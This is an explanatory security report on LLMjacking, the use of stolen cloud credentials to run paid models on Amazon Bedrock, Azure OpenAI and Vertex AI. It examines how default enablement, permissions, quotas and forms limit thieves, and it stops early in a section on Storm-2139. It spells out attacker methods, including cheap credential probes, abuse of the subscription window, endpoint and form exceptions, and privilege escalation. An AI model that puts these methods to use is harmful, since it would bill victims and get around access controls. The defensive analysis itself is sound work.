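# Default model access, quotas and regions on Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Vertex AI as security settings

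## What a stolen cloud credential can buy on a hosted model platform

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell access to large language models through a hosted model platform, a cloud service where customers send text to a model running on the provider's machines and pay according to use. Amazon's is Amazon Bedrock, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft's began as Azure OpenAI, which runs OpenAI's models in the Azure cloud, and now belongs to a wider product renamed Microsoft Foundry. Directions on Microsoft (2026) expected the renaming to confuse customers. Google's is Vertex AI, which became part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on April 22, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

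Microsoft says that an Azure OpenAI resource (Azure's term for one instance of a service) keeps its address and security configuration when a customer upgrades it to a Foundry resource. Security settings chosen years ago can therefore still apply.

Anyone who steals a working credential for one of these accounts can run models that someone else pays for. How much they can run depends on the account's settings: which models are enabled, how much the account may use per minute, which regions are available, and whether spending is capped. The provider sets many of these before a customer first signs in.

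All three platforms charge mainly by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, with separate prices for input and output. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* page listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5.50 per million input tokens and $33 per million output tokens in Virginia. At those prices, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost 2.75 cents. The same request to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model priced at $0.04 and $0.08 per million, cost about a hundredth of a cent, some 230 times less. The choice of platform seems to affect the price much less than the choice of model. *Comparing Anthropic API and AWS Bedrock Pricing* (2026), a blog post by the developer hikari-dev, gives the same base prices for Anthropic's Claude models on all three platforms, with a 10% surcharge for regional endpoints on Vertex AI.

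### LLMjacking

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run hosted AI models at the victim's expense. The security company Sysdig introduced the term in May 2024, modeling it on cryptojacking, which is mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. In *LLMjacking*, Brucato (2024) described thieves who broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a web framework, copied its cloud credentials, and tried to call Claude. Their script could test credentials against ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure and Vertex AI. Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a relay server that lets many users share a pool of stolen accounts without seeing the credentials, which suggested that the thieves were reselling access.

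Reselling stolen model access is now an established trade. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) presents findings by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, from a series of 2026 cases with victims in finance, retail, technology and transportation. The sellers bundle stolen keys into gateways that the Mandiant researchers call "LLM Mixers" and offer them on underground storefronts at a steep discount, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026).

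### What the thief may be holding

Cloud credentials vary widely in how much access they give and for how long. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, lists model API keys, cloud identity credentials, service account keys, GitHub tokens and active session tokens among the things Mandiant saw thieves use.

A long-lived AWS access key belongs to a named user and works until someone disables it. It carries all of that user's permissions, which may cover storage and databases as well as models. A thief who wants only models could still use any other permissions, possibly to gain wider ones.

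Other keys work for a single model service. An Azure API key is a fixed secret for one resource, and Microsoft warns that it "grants full access without role restrictions". Amazon Bedrock has short-term and long-term API keys. AWS's *API keys reference* says the short-term key expires within 12 hours, works only in the region where its owner generated it, and inherits its owner's permissions. The long-term key is a one-click option for people trying out the service, and AWS recommends against using it for much else. It is more useful to a thief because it lasts longer.

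A service account is an identity for software rather than a person (Azure's nearest equivalent is the service principal). Anyone who copies its key can do whatever its owners allowed the software to do. An administrator's identity is the most valuable, because its holder can change the settings by switching on models, creating new identities or asking for higher limits. The thief may not need the administrator's password, since a stolen session token is proof of a login that has already happened.

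### Permission to call, and permission to change settings

The most important difference between these credentials is whether they let the holder only call models or also change the account's settings to make more models callable. The right to change settings is called management permission.

Of the three platforms, Azure most clearly separates calling models from deploying them. Microsoft distinguishes the "control plane", where people create resources and model deployments, from the "data plane", where programs call the models. A deployment is a named instance of a model, and someone must create it before anyone can call the model. According to Microsoft's table of roles, an employee with the Cognitive Services OpenAI User role can call existing deployments but cannot create them. The OpenAI Contributor role adds the right to create them. An API key alone should also work only with deployments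 that already exist on its resource, because Azure authorizes the creation of deployments through roles.

Someone with the Cognitive Services Contributor role on Azure OpenAI cannot call models by signing in, but can copy the resource's API keys and use them to call models without signing in. A thief who steals that identity can therefore, in practice, both manage the resource and call its models.

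On Bedrock, the two permissions often come together. AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock* explains that when a customer generates a long-term Bedrock key, AWS automatically attaches a ready-made policy, *AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess*, to the user who owns it. The policy allows that user to call any model, subscribe to other companies' models through Bedrock, and buy provisioned throughput, which is reserved capacity. It restricts access to the rest of the AWS account much more than access to Bedrock.

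A case from May 2026 shows why a thief would want the wider permission. Business Standard (2026), citing the security company CrowdStrike, describes an attacker with a long-term access key who at first could not reach the models. The attacker obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions, and completed the model-access requirements in the cloud's administrative console, then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Sugue reports that in several of Mandiant's cases, too, the intruder activated model services that the victim had never turned on, which means that a company that uses no AI can still be billed for it.

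### The checks a request must pass

Someone with a stolen AWS access key can send a single prompt to Claude on Bedrock only if six conditions are met.

1. **Identity permission.** AWS matches the key to a user and looks for a permission that covers the call.
2. **Organization policy.** This is a rule set above individual accounts, which their administrators cannot override. If it denies the call, the user's own permissions make no difference.
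3. **Model enablement.** The account must have completed any step that the platform requires before first use of that model. AWS has done most of this in advance since October 2025, when it published *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*.
4. **Region.** The request goes to the address of a particular region, and the platform must offer the model there.
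5. **Rate quota.** The account must still be under its limit on requests or tokens for that minute or day. Above the limit, the platform refuses the request.
6. **Billing status.** The account must have a valid way to pay and must not have hit a spending cap, if it has one.

Real platforms do not run these checks in strict order. Bedrock requires a valid payment method, among other conditions, to subscribe to another company's model, so AWS checks part of the billing status during enablement. The subscription also runs in the background, and AWS's *Request access to models* says that calls may succeed during this setup, which can take up to 15 minutes, before a missing condition stops them.

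Rejected requests help the thief because different errors point to different checks. The attackers in Brucato's report asked Claude for a reply with a maximum length of minus one token, which is invalid, so the request cost nothing. An error about the invalid number meant that the credential had permission and the model was enabled, whereas "access denied" would have meant that one or the other was missing. Azure also returns different errors for a bad key (401) and a missing role (403). Bedrock has a command that reports authorization, agreement and regional availability for a model separately, and the standard policy on long-term keys permits it.

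The customer and the provider divide responsibility for the six checks unevenly.

| Check | Where it starts | Who can tighten it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity permission | The customer grants it, often with a ready-made role or policy from the provider | Customer |
| Organization policy | No models denied | Customer's central administrators |
| Model enablement | Bedrock: most models on. Azure: nothing callable without a deployment. Vertex AI: varies with the model | Customer, within what the provider allows |
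| Region | The provider decides where each model runs | Customer, by denying regions |
| Rate quota | The provider's default, though a new account may get less | Provider; on Azure the customer also sets a limit for each deployment |
| Billing status | The customer supplies a payment method | Customer, where the platform offers a cap |

The provider's defaults mostly determine which models are enabled, where they run and how fast an account can use them, but customers are left to write nearly all the rules that block access outright. Some top-end models are exceptions. For example, Claude Mythos 5 on Bedrock requires approval, so an ordinary stolen credential would not give access to it.

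### How large the loss can get

These settings combine into an upper limit on what a thief can cost the victim:

**Ceiling on loss per minute = the sum, over every model and region the credential can reach, of (quota in tokens per minute × price per token)**

**Total loss = loss per minute × minutes until someone cuts off access**

The number of terms in the sum depends on permissions, policies, model enablement and regions, while quotas and prices set the size of each term. A spending cap, where one exists, can reduce the number of minutes by stopping usage early.

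Brucato's 2024 estimate applies this calculation to one model, Claude 2. Input then cost $0.008 per thousand tokens and output $0.024, an average of $0.016. Bedrock's quota was 500,000 tokens a minute, so using all of it cost $8 a minute in one region. Across four regions, that came to $32 a minute, or $46,080 a day. The average assumes equal amounts of input and output. The daily total would have been about $23,000 with input alone and about $69,000 with output alone.

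Brucato's worst-case estimate uses a model and prices that are long out of date, and actual bills have since exceeded it. Muncaster reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, or about $69 a minute, which is more than twice the estimate. At some organizations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

Cutting off a stolen credential can take longer than expected. Microsoft warns that when a customer switches off key access to a Foundry resource, the old keys usually stop working within a few minutes but can last for several hours, because the gateway that checks them uses a stored copy of the settings. Three extra hours at $69 a minute would add more than $12,000. One attacker in Mandiant's cases kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts, a method the researchers call "burn and rotate", while watching the victim's charges rise in the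 billing interface. The customer can stop such an attacker only by finding the identity that is creating the accounts.

The ceiling can be too high or too low. Actual use may fall well below it, because the thief has too few buyers or because a limit on requests takes effect before the limit on tokens. In CrowdStrike's case, the attacker sent 200,000 requests, but a quota may have blocked many of them. A thief with management permission can also raise the ceiling. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, notes that intruders sometimes request higher quotas. They can also buy reserved capacity or rent AI processors, and a sum of tokens includes neither. It also leaves out the harm to the victim's own applications, which stop getting answers once the thief has used up the quota they share.

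The victim's cost is also a poor guide to the thief's income. In one case Sugue describes, a resale service ran up almost $1 million in model costs on a victim's account while charging its customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. It would have needed to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. The seller pays nothing for the tokens, so even a very low price is profitable, and an unlimited plan gives buyers no reason to limit their use.

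## Model enablement on Amazon Bedrock, before and after October 2025

Until August 2025, models on Amazon Bedrock were off by default, and someone in the account had to request each one before anyone could call it. AWS removed this step for two models that month and for most of the others in October, and the first call to a model now completes much of the remaining setup. This made Bedrock easier to use, but it also made some stolen credentials more valuable, mainly those that let a thief call models but not change the account's settings.

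### The Model Access page

A new AWS account used to start without access to any Bedrock models. A user with sufficient permissions had to request them in the AWS console. *How can I get access to Bedrock models*, an answer on AWS's question-and-answer site re:Post, explains that an approved request gave every user in the account access to the model.

AWS still documents the procedure because it applies in GovCloud, the AWS regions for US government work. On the Model Access page, an administrator selects individual models or all of them at once, reads the license terms and submits the request. Anyone who wants Anthropic's models must also describe the intended use in a form, and the answers determine whether they get access. Changes can take several minutes to appear.

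The page therefore turned model access on or off for the whole account. Identity permissions controlled which developers, web servers or test scripts within the account could use a model.

Customers had trouble automating the request. A post on DEV Community quotes a reply from AWS Support that customers could activate models only through the console. But the console itself sent requests to AWS, and any program with the right credentials could send the same ones. Permiso, a security company, observed thieves using these undocumented requests by 2024, according to its report *When AI Gets Hijacked*.

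### What AWS changed in August and October 2025

AWS began by removing the access request for two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. It had added them to Bedrock on August 5, 2025, and opened them to all Bedrock users two weeks later. In *Amazon Bedrock now provides simplified access to OpenAI open weight models* (2025), AWS also announced that new serverless models, which it runs so that customers need not rent or manage machines, would launch without an access request and that existing ones would soon follow.

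On October 15, 2025, AWS opened access to all serverless models in its commercial (non-GovCloud) regions. It also retired the Model Access page and the *PutFoundationModelEntitlement* permission, which had let its holder enable a model.

AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains why the company removed the separate page where customers had to enable each model. The page had made Bedrock unusual, since other AWS services relied on the standard permission system. Removing it let developers start using a model "without additional setup steps". AWS also assured customers that any model they had blocked through a permission policy would stay blocked.

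That assurance was narrower than it might seem, because it didn't protect customers who had kept a model off simply by never requesting it. Policies against a model still work, but not requesting it stopped being enough in October 2025. Any customers who had denied *PutFoundationModelEntitlement* to most of their staff so that only a central team could switch models on also lost that control, because AWS now ignores policy statements about the retired permission. AWS told customers who had relied on the page to use identity policies and service control policies (SCPs) instead, which had to be written.

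### The first call to a model today

The seller of a model determines what happens on the first call. Amazon sells its own models and, according to AWS, those of DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Meta, Qwen and OpenAI. Anyone with permission to call these models can do so at once. Anthropic, Cohere and Stability AI sell theirs through AWS Marketplace, an online store for other companies' products, and the account needs a subscription, according to *Simplify multi-account access to Amazon Bedrock models with managed entitlements*, an AWS blog post reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub. Subscribing means accepting the seller's terms, and the account still pays for what it uses.

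As of July 2026, AWS describes the first call to a Marketplace model this way:

1. A program calls the model. By doing so, the customer accepts the seller's license agreement.
2. Bedrock starts the subscription in the background. For this to work, the caller needs Marketplace permissions to subscribe, unsubscribe and view subscriptions.
3. The account must have a valid payment method for Marketplace purchases. For Anthropic's models, it must usually also have a completed use-case form.
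4. Setup takes up to 15 minutes, and calls may succeed in the meantime.
5. If nothing is missing, the subscription goes through and calls keep working. Otherwise it fails, and later calls return an "access denied" error. Once someone grants the missing permissions, the subscription can take another two minutes.

During the 15 minutes, a thief could use a model that the stolen credential cannot properly enable. Muncaster reported daily bills of $100,000, or about $69 a minute, and 15 minutes at that rate would cost about $1,000. This is close to a worst case, because AWS promises only that calls "may succeed", and an account's quota may be far too low for such spending. AWS does not state whether retrying after a failed subscription would start another 15 minutes.

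In *Beyond valid credentials*, written for the security company Datadog, McCloskey (2026) examined a script that tests stolen AWS keys. The script sends a model the word "ping", limits the reply to four tokens so that the test costs almost nothing, and treats any reply as proof of usable access. With a Marketplace model, that access might end a few minutes later, so the result could mislead the thief.

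The same test might also enable the model. If the key has the Marketplace permissions and the account meets the other conditions, even a one-word message can start the subscription. Under the old system, a thief who found a model switched off had to request access separately.

#### One subscription serves the whole account

A subscription belongs to the AWS account. Once any user has completed it, every user with permission to call the model can do so without Marketplace permissions. If a data scientist tried Claude once in March, a thief who steals a web server's key in September can therefore call Claude too, provided that the key's permissions cover the model.

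Customers can limit which identities start subscriptions. AWS re:Post's *How do I resolve "Access denied" errors when I try to invoke* describes two options. An application can subscribe on its first call, or an administrator can activate the model beforehand, which keeps Marketplace permissions off the application's credential. AWS's sample policy for the first option grants those permissions only for a named product and for requests that come through Bedrock, so someone who stole the credential could not use them to buy other Marketplace products. Long-term Bedrock keys include permission to subscribe by default.

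### Why denying the subscription does not keep a model off

AWS warns that customers cannot block the first call to Claude just by denying users permission to subscribe to it, because Bedrock starts the subscription automatically in the background. Later calls should fail if the account has no subscription. AWS re:Post describes the same sequence.

The denial also has gaps. It has no effect once another user has subscribed, because callers then no longer need the permission. A denial that names particular products does not cover models that AWS adds later. Models from Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and other developers whose models Amazon sells itself have no Marketplace product number, so the denial cannot name them.

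Deleting the agreement after a theft does not block access to the model either, because the next call creates it again. If a company cancels an unwanted Claude subscription but the thief still has a credential that can subscribe, the subscription could be back within minutes.

In both cases, AWS advises customers to deny the calls themselves. If an organization's lawyers must review a license before anyone accepts it, AWS likewise advises blocking the model until they have reviewed the terms. Without a block, a thief could accept the license on the victim's behalf just by sending a prompt, at least as far as AWS's process is concerned.

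### Exceptions to the usual process

#### Models that Amazon sells itself

The group of models that need no subscription became more important after October 2025. The first OpenAI models that AWS opened to everyone were two open-weight models. By August 2026, Bedrock also listed the expensive GPT-5.6 Sol. Amazon sells OpenAI's models itself, so a credential with permission to call any model can call GPT-5.6 Sol without a Marketplace subscription or a use-case form.

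#### Anthropic's use-case form

Anthropic still requires a form from first-time customers. It has fields for the company's name, website and industry, whether the users are inside or outside the company, and the intended use. An individual without a company website can give a portfolio or a GitHub profile. Customers can submit the form in the console or programmatically, and AWS grants access immediately afterward, which leaves no time for anyone to check the answers first.

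One form covers an account, or every account in an organization if it is submitted from the management account, which controls the others. This saves large companies from filing the same form hundreds of times. But it also removes the form requirement from accounts where nobody has ever used Claude, which is where it would otherwise be most useful as a security barrier.

The form still stops some thieves, or at least some of their tools. The script that McCloskey examined has a special mode for testing Claude, which stops testing Claude in a region if AWS responds that the account has not submitted its use-case details. According to a comment in the code, the missing form blocks every Claude model on the account. The script's general test continues with other companies' models. Whoever wrote the script evidently expected to find accounts without the form often enough to add a check for it,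 and chose to skip Claude on those accounts instead of filling in the form.

No good count exists of how often this happens. In *Одно слово «ping» открывает хакерам чужие нейросети*, a Russian news summary of Datadog's findings, Antipov (2026) reports similar suspicious activity at 12 organizations within 30 days. Most of those attackers failed even to list the available models. In one case they obtained the list, but AWS then denied them access to Anthropic's models. A missing form normally produces a "not found" error (404), so a missing permission or subscription seems a likelier cause of the denial. Datadog did not link the scripts to any of these incidents.

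#### The bedrock-mantle endpoint

An endpoint is the web address to which a program sends its requests. Bedrock has two for each region, *bedrock-runtime* and the newer *bedrock-mantle*. AWS does not require customers to submit Anthropic's form to call Claude models through *bedrock-mantle*. According to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, the same underlying system runs the models for both endpoints.

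This is a large exception. In June 2026, AWS introduced a console designed around *bedrock-mantle* (*Amazon Bedrock launches a redesigned console optimized for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs*, 2026). AWS's list of endpoints now marks *bedrock-runtime* as recommended, but AWS says it still supports applications that use *bedrock-mantle*.

A thief whom the form blocks on *bedrock-runtime* may therefore still be able to call Claude on *bedrock-mantle*. The stolen credential would need the separate permissions that *bedrock-mantle* requires. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists two for anyone using a Bedrock API key: one to run a model and one to authenticate with the key. An administrator would normally have both, but an application whose policy covers only the older Bedrock actions would not. McCloskey's script tests models through the Converse interface, which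 AWS offers only on *bedrock-runtime*, so it could reject a key that would have worked on *bedrock-mantle*.

Some models on the newer endpoint have their own enablement step. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called* (2026) reports that a call to Claude Fable 5 succeeded on July 5, 2026, after the tester set a data retention mode. According to the documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, the customer uses this setting to allow Bedrock to share prompts and replies with Anthropic and keep them for up to 30 days for safety review. OpenClaw's example changes the setting with a single request, using the same Bedrock API key that the assistant uses to call models.

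A thief with a suitable key might be able to send that request too, but doing so would expose the stolen traffic to review. At least some thieves care about this. Permiso found that a popular reverse proxy for sharing stolen accounts by default skips any account with prompt logging turned on.

#### GovCloud

GovCloud kept the manual process. AWS links each GovCloud account to a commercial account, which handles billing. To use a third-party model, the customer must first enable it in the commercial account, where a single call in the right region is enough, and then on GovCloud's Model Access page. Amazon's models need only the GovCloud step. AWS re:Post's *Configuring Bedrock foundation model access in GovCloud* notes that access may take a few minutes to carry over between the accounts.

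### Whether the old step stopped thieves

Removing the Model Access page would have weakened security only if the page had stopped attackers. Two groups of researchers observed attackers who encountered it in 2024, and both saw them get past it.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) reports that attackers had begun enabling models themselves. When Sysdig first described this kind of theft four months earlier, the attackers were using models that their victims had already enabled. In the newer attacks, they listed the models on offer, checked which were available and then sent the request to enable one. Sysdig published a log entry in which this request succeeded for Jamba-Instruct, a model from AI21. AWS rejected the use-case forms that the attackers submitted in the activity Sysdig observed, and the form data was missing in the example it published.

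Sysdig concluded that the need to activate models "should not be considered a security measure", since attackers could do it for the victim.

In June 2024, Permiso researchers set up a honeypot, a decoy account for watching attackers, and turned on logging of every prompt and reply. On June 25 they put the account's access key in a file on GitHub, imitating leaks that had hit their clients. Attackers tried to use the key on Bedrock within minutes, and attempts came from 12 networks over the next six weeks. The requests included checks for available models, attempts to enable them and calls to run them.

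The form delayed these attackers only briefly. They reused an account's existing use-case form or filled one in if there was none. Permiso saw them do this both by hand in the console and with programs. One attacker often gave the website of Smiles, a Brazilian frequent-flyer program, as the company's website. Another log entry, from July 8, shows AWS refusing a call to Claude 3 Sonnet because the account did not have access to the model. By early August, an attacker was running a sexual role-play service on the honeypot, making more than 75,000 successful calls in two days. AWS then blocked the account from launching more Bedrock resources.

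These findings show that the step did little against a thief who had management permission, but much less about thieves without it. Sysdig's successful example necessarily came from an identity allowed to enable models. The user in Permiso's published logs is called "administrator", which suggests broad permissions, although Permiso does not list them. Neither group tested a key that could only call models.

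#### The credentials it did stop

The old enablement step did limit credentials that could only call models. For example, if a customer-service chatbot's access key had permission to call any Bedrock model but not to change settings, a thief with that key could use only the models the company had enabled, because the key could not be used to enable others.

How much this helped depended on the account. A company that had never used Bedrock would have had few such keys to steal, since nobody had a reason to create one. A thief there was more likely to hold an administrator's key, which could enable any model. At a company that already used Claude's most expensive model, the step did not stop a thief from using it too. It helped most at companies that used cheap models and had never requested the expensive ones.

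Suppose the chatbot runs on Gemma 3 4B. Under the old rule, a thief who stole its key could run only Gemma if the company had enabled no other model. Under the current rule, the thief can also call GPT-5.6 Sol, where the same request can cost 230 times as much.

The company could prevent this by giving the chatbot permission to call only Gemma. That would protect the company better than the Model Access page did, because the limit would hold even after a colleague started using GPT-5.6 Sol in the same account. This is a good argument for AWS's decision to rely on permissions, but someone has to write the narrow policy, whereas the old default also protected companies that had written a careless one.

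The table compares what a thief can do with three kinds of stolen credential when the account has never used the model. It assumes that no policy blocks the model, the account has a valid payment method and the thief uses *bedrock-runtime*.

| What the credential permits | Under the old rule | Now, if Amazon sells the model | Now, if the model needs a Marketplace subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling any model | Refused | Works at once | May work for up to 15 minutes, then stops |
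| Calling any model and subscribing, but no other settings | Refused | Works at once | Works, but Claude also needs a completed form |
| Full administration | Works after a request | Works at once | Works, and the thief can submit the form for Claude |

Since the October 2025 change, a thief with a stolen key that can only call models has been able to use a group of models that the key couldn't call before. A thief with an administrator's key could already get access to those models, so the change saved only a request or two.

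### Intrusions since the change

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an AWS account on November 28, 2025, about six weeks after AWS retired the Model Access page. The attacker broke in using credentials from publicly readable storage. These credentials gave only restricted permissions on Bedrock, but they also let the attacker change the code of programs on Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs on demand. One of those programs ran with administrator rights. The attacker replaced its code with a script that created new access keys for an administrator, and ran the script successfully within eight minutes of stealing the credentials.

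A credential that looks limited within Bedrock may not be limited at all. The stolen user's other permissions gave the attacker a way to become an administrator, and the old enablement step would probably not have stopped the attacker after that.

The attacker then checked that prompt logging was off and called nine models. Amazon itself sells four of them (DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and Amazon's Nova Premier and Titan Image Generator), so under the new rules they needed no enablement. Before October, someone would have had to request access to each. The other five were Cohere's Embed v3 and four Claude models. For certain Claude models, the attacker had to go through the Marketplace and accept an agreement.

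It is not clear why the attacker needed to do that, since AWS says the first call starts the subscription automatically. The attacker may have accepted the agreements separately, or the log may show what Bedrock did in the background with the attacker's permissions. Brucato and Clark do not mention the use-case form. The victim was already using AI and the account belonged to a larger organization, so someone may well have submitted the form before the attack.

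The security company Fortinet investigated a simpler case, which Ahmed (2026) reported in September 2026 in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*. Red Sky Alliance, a threat-intelligence company, reposted Fortinet's findings. The attacker used a leaked, long-lived key with full administrator permissions to create a new user, subscribe to one or more models through the Marketplace, and run those models at the victim's expense. Fortinet does not mention a use-case form here either, and it does not name the models.

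In both cases, the remaining step after October 2025 was to accept a Marketplace agreement, which an administrator could do easily. The attacker in CrowdStrike's May 2026 case also raised their permissions before completing the model-access requirements in the console. None of these cases shows what a thief can do with a call-only key under the new rules, although the rules changed most for those keys.

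In Fortinet's case, the attacker could have kept running the models through the new user if the victim had disabled only the leaked key. Once the administrator's key had completed the subscription, any other identity in the account needed only permission to call the model. Fortinet adds that attackers in such cases typically also create a Bedrock API key for the new user, which the victim would have to find and disable too.

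## Model enablement on Azure OpenAI and Vertex AI

Azure OpenAI and Vertex AI still require a separate step to make a model available before anyone can call it, a step that Bedrock mostly dropped in October 2025. On Azure, someone must create a deployment of each model. On Vertex AI, someone must enable the service for each project and then enable Claude and some other third-party models individually. On both platforms, a thief who can only call models is limited to those the victim has already made available. Each Azure deployment makes one model available, while enabling Vertex AI makes nearly all of Google's own models available.

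### From subscription to deployment on Azure

An Azure customer needs a subscription, a resource and a deployment before sending a first prompt. The subscription is the account that receives the bill. Within it, the customer creates one or more Azure OpenAI resources, each with its own web address and API keys. Within a resource, the customer creates deployments, choosing a model, a name and a share of the subscription's rate quota for each one. Programs send requests to the resource's address and specify the deployment by name.

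Microsoft gives a new subscription a default quota for most models, so anyone with the right permission can usually create a deployment without asking Microsoft first. A standard deployment is pay-as-you-go and adds nothing to the bill until someone uses it.

#### What a resource key reaches

Suppose a retailer has one Azure OpenAI resource for its customer-service chatbot, and the resource's only deployment is GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. A thief who finds the resource's API key in the chatbot's code can run GPT-4.1 nano up to the deployment's rate limit. A request for GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, fails because the resource has no deployment of it, even though Microsoft offers Astra to all its customers.

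The thief also needs the resource's address and the deployment's name, but these are not hard to get. A program that calls the model needs all three, so they are likely to be close together in its code or settings. Deployment names are also often easy to guess. For example, Microsoft's sample code calls a GPT-4o deployment "gpt-4o".

A key covers the whole resource, including deployments added later. If the retailer's developers put Astra on the chatbot's resource in the autumn, a key stolen in the spring will work for Astra too. The retailer could avoid this by creating a separate resource for the new project, because a key for one resource does not work on another. Microsoft allows up to 30 resources in each region.

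A key can do slightly more than send prompts. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing against people it accuses of using stolen Azure keys, explains that the data plane has two parts. One runs the models, and the other handles file uploads, large batches of requests and fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the customer's own examples. Keys work for data-plane requests, so a thief could probably run up charges by starting a fine-tuning job. To use the resulting model, the thief would still need a new deployment, which is created through the control plane.

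#### What management permission adds

If the thief instead steals the login of an engineer with the Cognitive Services OpenAI Contributor role, the thief can create a deployment of Astra on the chatbot's resource and start calling it. Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a standard price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost the retailer 4.5 cents, compared with 2.75 cents for GPT-5.6 Sol on Bedrock.

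That role works only on existing resources. Someone with the broader Cognitive Services Contributor role can also create new ones, according to Microsoft, and the general Owner and Contributor roles on a subscription apply to everything in it. An administrator may hold one of these roles for reasons unrelated to AI. A thief with that administrator's login could create the resource, the deployment and the key, even at a company that has never used Azure OpenAI and so has no resource key to steal.

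The thief could keep using that key after the company resets the administrator's password, because an API key belongs to the resource, not to the person who created it. The company would have to find the new resource and delete it or replace its keys. The new user in Fortinet's AWS case posed the same problem.

### The registration form that once gated Azure OpenAI

For its first year and a half of general availability, Azure OpenAI required customers to apply for access before taking any of the other steps to enable a model. Microsoft's January 2023 launch announcement told companies that they could "apply for access". Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* (2023) reported that developers had to apply under the Limited Access Framework and that Microsoft planned to vet how they used the service.

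Customers had to complete the form for their subscription before they could create a resource. *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working* (Shitrit, 2024), a post on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, describes an error at that step on July 20, 2024. Another user in the thread, Jozef Kučerík, recalled that Microsoft used to review each applicant's intended use before approving or refusing it. With Anthropic's form on Bedrock, by contrast, customers get access as soon as they submit it.

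Microsoft dropped the general application requirement that summer. A Microsoft employee was still sending Shitrit a link to the application on July 21, but by September 24 Kučerík had noticed that the documentation now listed all Azure customers as eligible. Microsoft's *Limited access for Azure OpenAI Service* still called the product a "Limited Access service" but said customers needed a form only to change content filters or abuse monitoring. The change was quiet enough that Efff dd (2025), in *OpenAI per Subscription*, was still asking about it in February 2025, when a volunteer moderator confirmed that the access form was gone.

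Azure Government, the separate cloud for US public bodies, kept its own registration requirement. Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* required customers to register every use case and allowed them to use the models only for purposes listed on the form.

#### Which thieves the form affected

The application form did not stop someone with a stolen resource key. Microsoft had to approve a customer's application before the customer could have a resource and its key, so anyone who stole the key could use the access already approved for that customer.

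Before the summer of 2024, a thief who had stolen an administrator's login at a company that had never applied for Azure OpenAI access would have had to submit an application in the company's name and wait for a decision. Some might have tried, given that attackers on Bedrock filled in Anthropic's form with the website of a frequent-flyer program, but Microsoft's review at least gave someone a chance to notice. Since then, such a thief has been able to create a resource and a deployment straight away.

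Microsoft's change therefore didn't let thieves do anything more with a resource key, but it removed an obstacle for those with management permission. AWS's later change mainly helped thieves whose credentials only allowed them to call models.

#### New models that start behind a form

Microsoft has continued to require registration for some of its newest models. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* shows that customers had to register for o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, in September 2024, when Microsoft had just dropped the general registration form. They also had to register for o1 in December. These requirements tended to be temporary. *Diff Insight Report* (2025), an independent log of edits to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft had deleted the registration notice for o1 and o3-mini by March 8, 2025.

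GPT-5 followed a similar course. In September 2025, Microsoft required registration for the full model but not for its smaller versions or the chat version (Microsoft, 2025), and its release notes listed the same requirement for GPT-5-codex, which writes software. By May 2026, Microsoft's model list had no registration notice for any of them. Microsoft widened access to GPT-6 Astra faster, releasing it through a limited access program on September 3, 2026 and opening it to every Foundry customer by September 14.

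Some models stay restricted for longer. In May 2026, customers still had to register for computer-use-preview, an experimental model that controls a mouse and keyboard, even if Microsoft had already approved them for another restricted model. Microsoft restricted GPT-5.5 through quota instead of a registration form. Azure sorts subscriptions into numbered tiers. Those in tiers 5 and 6 had GPT-5.5 quota from the start, while customers in some lower tiers had to request it before they could deploy the model. This rule probably protects small customers most, because an attacker who took over a large company's higher-tier subscription could deploy the model at once.

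All of these restrictions apply to creating a deployment. Once an approved customer has deployed a restricted model, anyone with the resource's key can call it. Approval can also carry over from one model to the next. For example, Microsoft exempted customers who already had access to o3 from applying for GPT-5. A thief with management permission at one of those companies would also have been exempt.

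#### Content filters and abuse monitoring

Azure OpenAI's content filter checks prompts and replies for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. Any customer can currently adjust how severe content must be before the filter blocks it. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter partly or fully off, or to change abuse monitoring, the system that looks for patterns of misuse. Microsoft accepts these requests only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program.

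These approvals make some customers more attractive targets for thieves who want a model to produce prohibited material. A thief with a management identity from a company without approval could loosen the filter within the permitted range but not remove it. If the company has approval, a plain resource key might be enough to reach a deployment with no filter. Microsoft normally keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days to investigate misuse, but not for customers who have permission to turn monitoring off and have done so, so a theft from one of them would leave Microsoft with less evidence.

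### Storm-2139 and the reach of a stolen key

The best-documented theft of Azure OpenAI keys involves a group known as Storm-2139. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to make images its rules forbid, and found that the keys had been stolen. It sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December. Security Affairs divides the participants into those who created the tools, those who adapted and supplied them, and those who used them.

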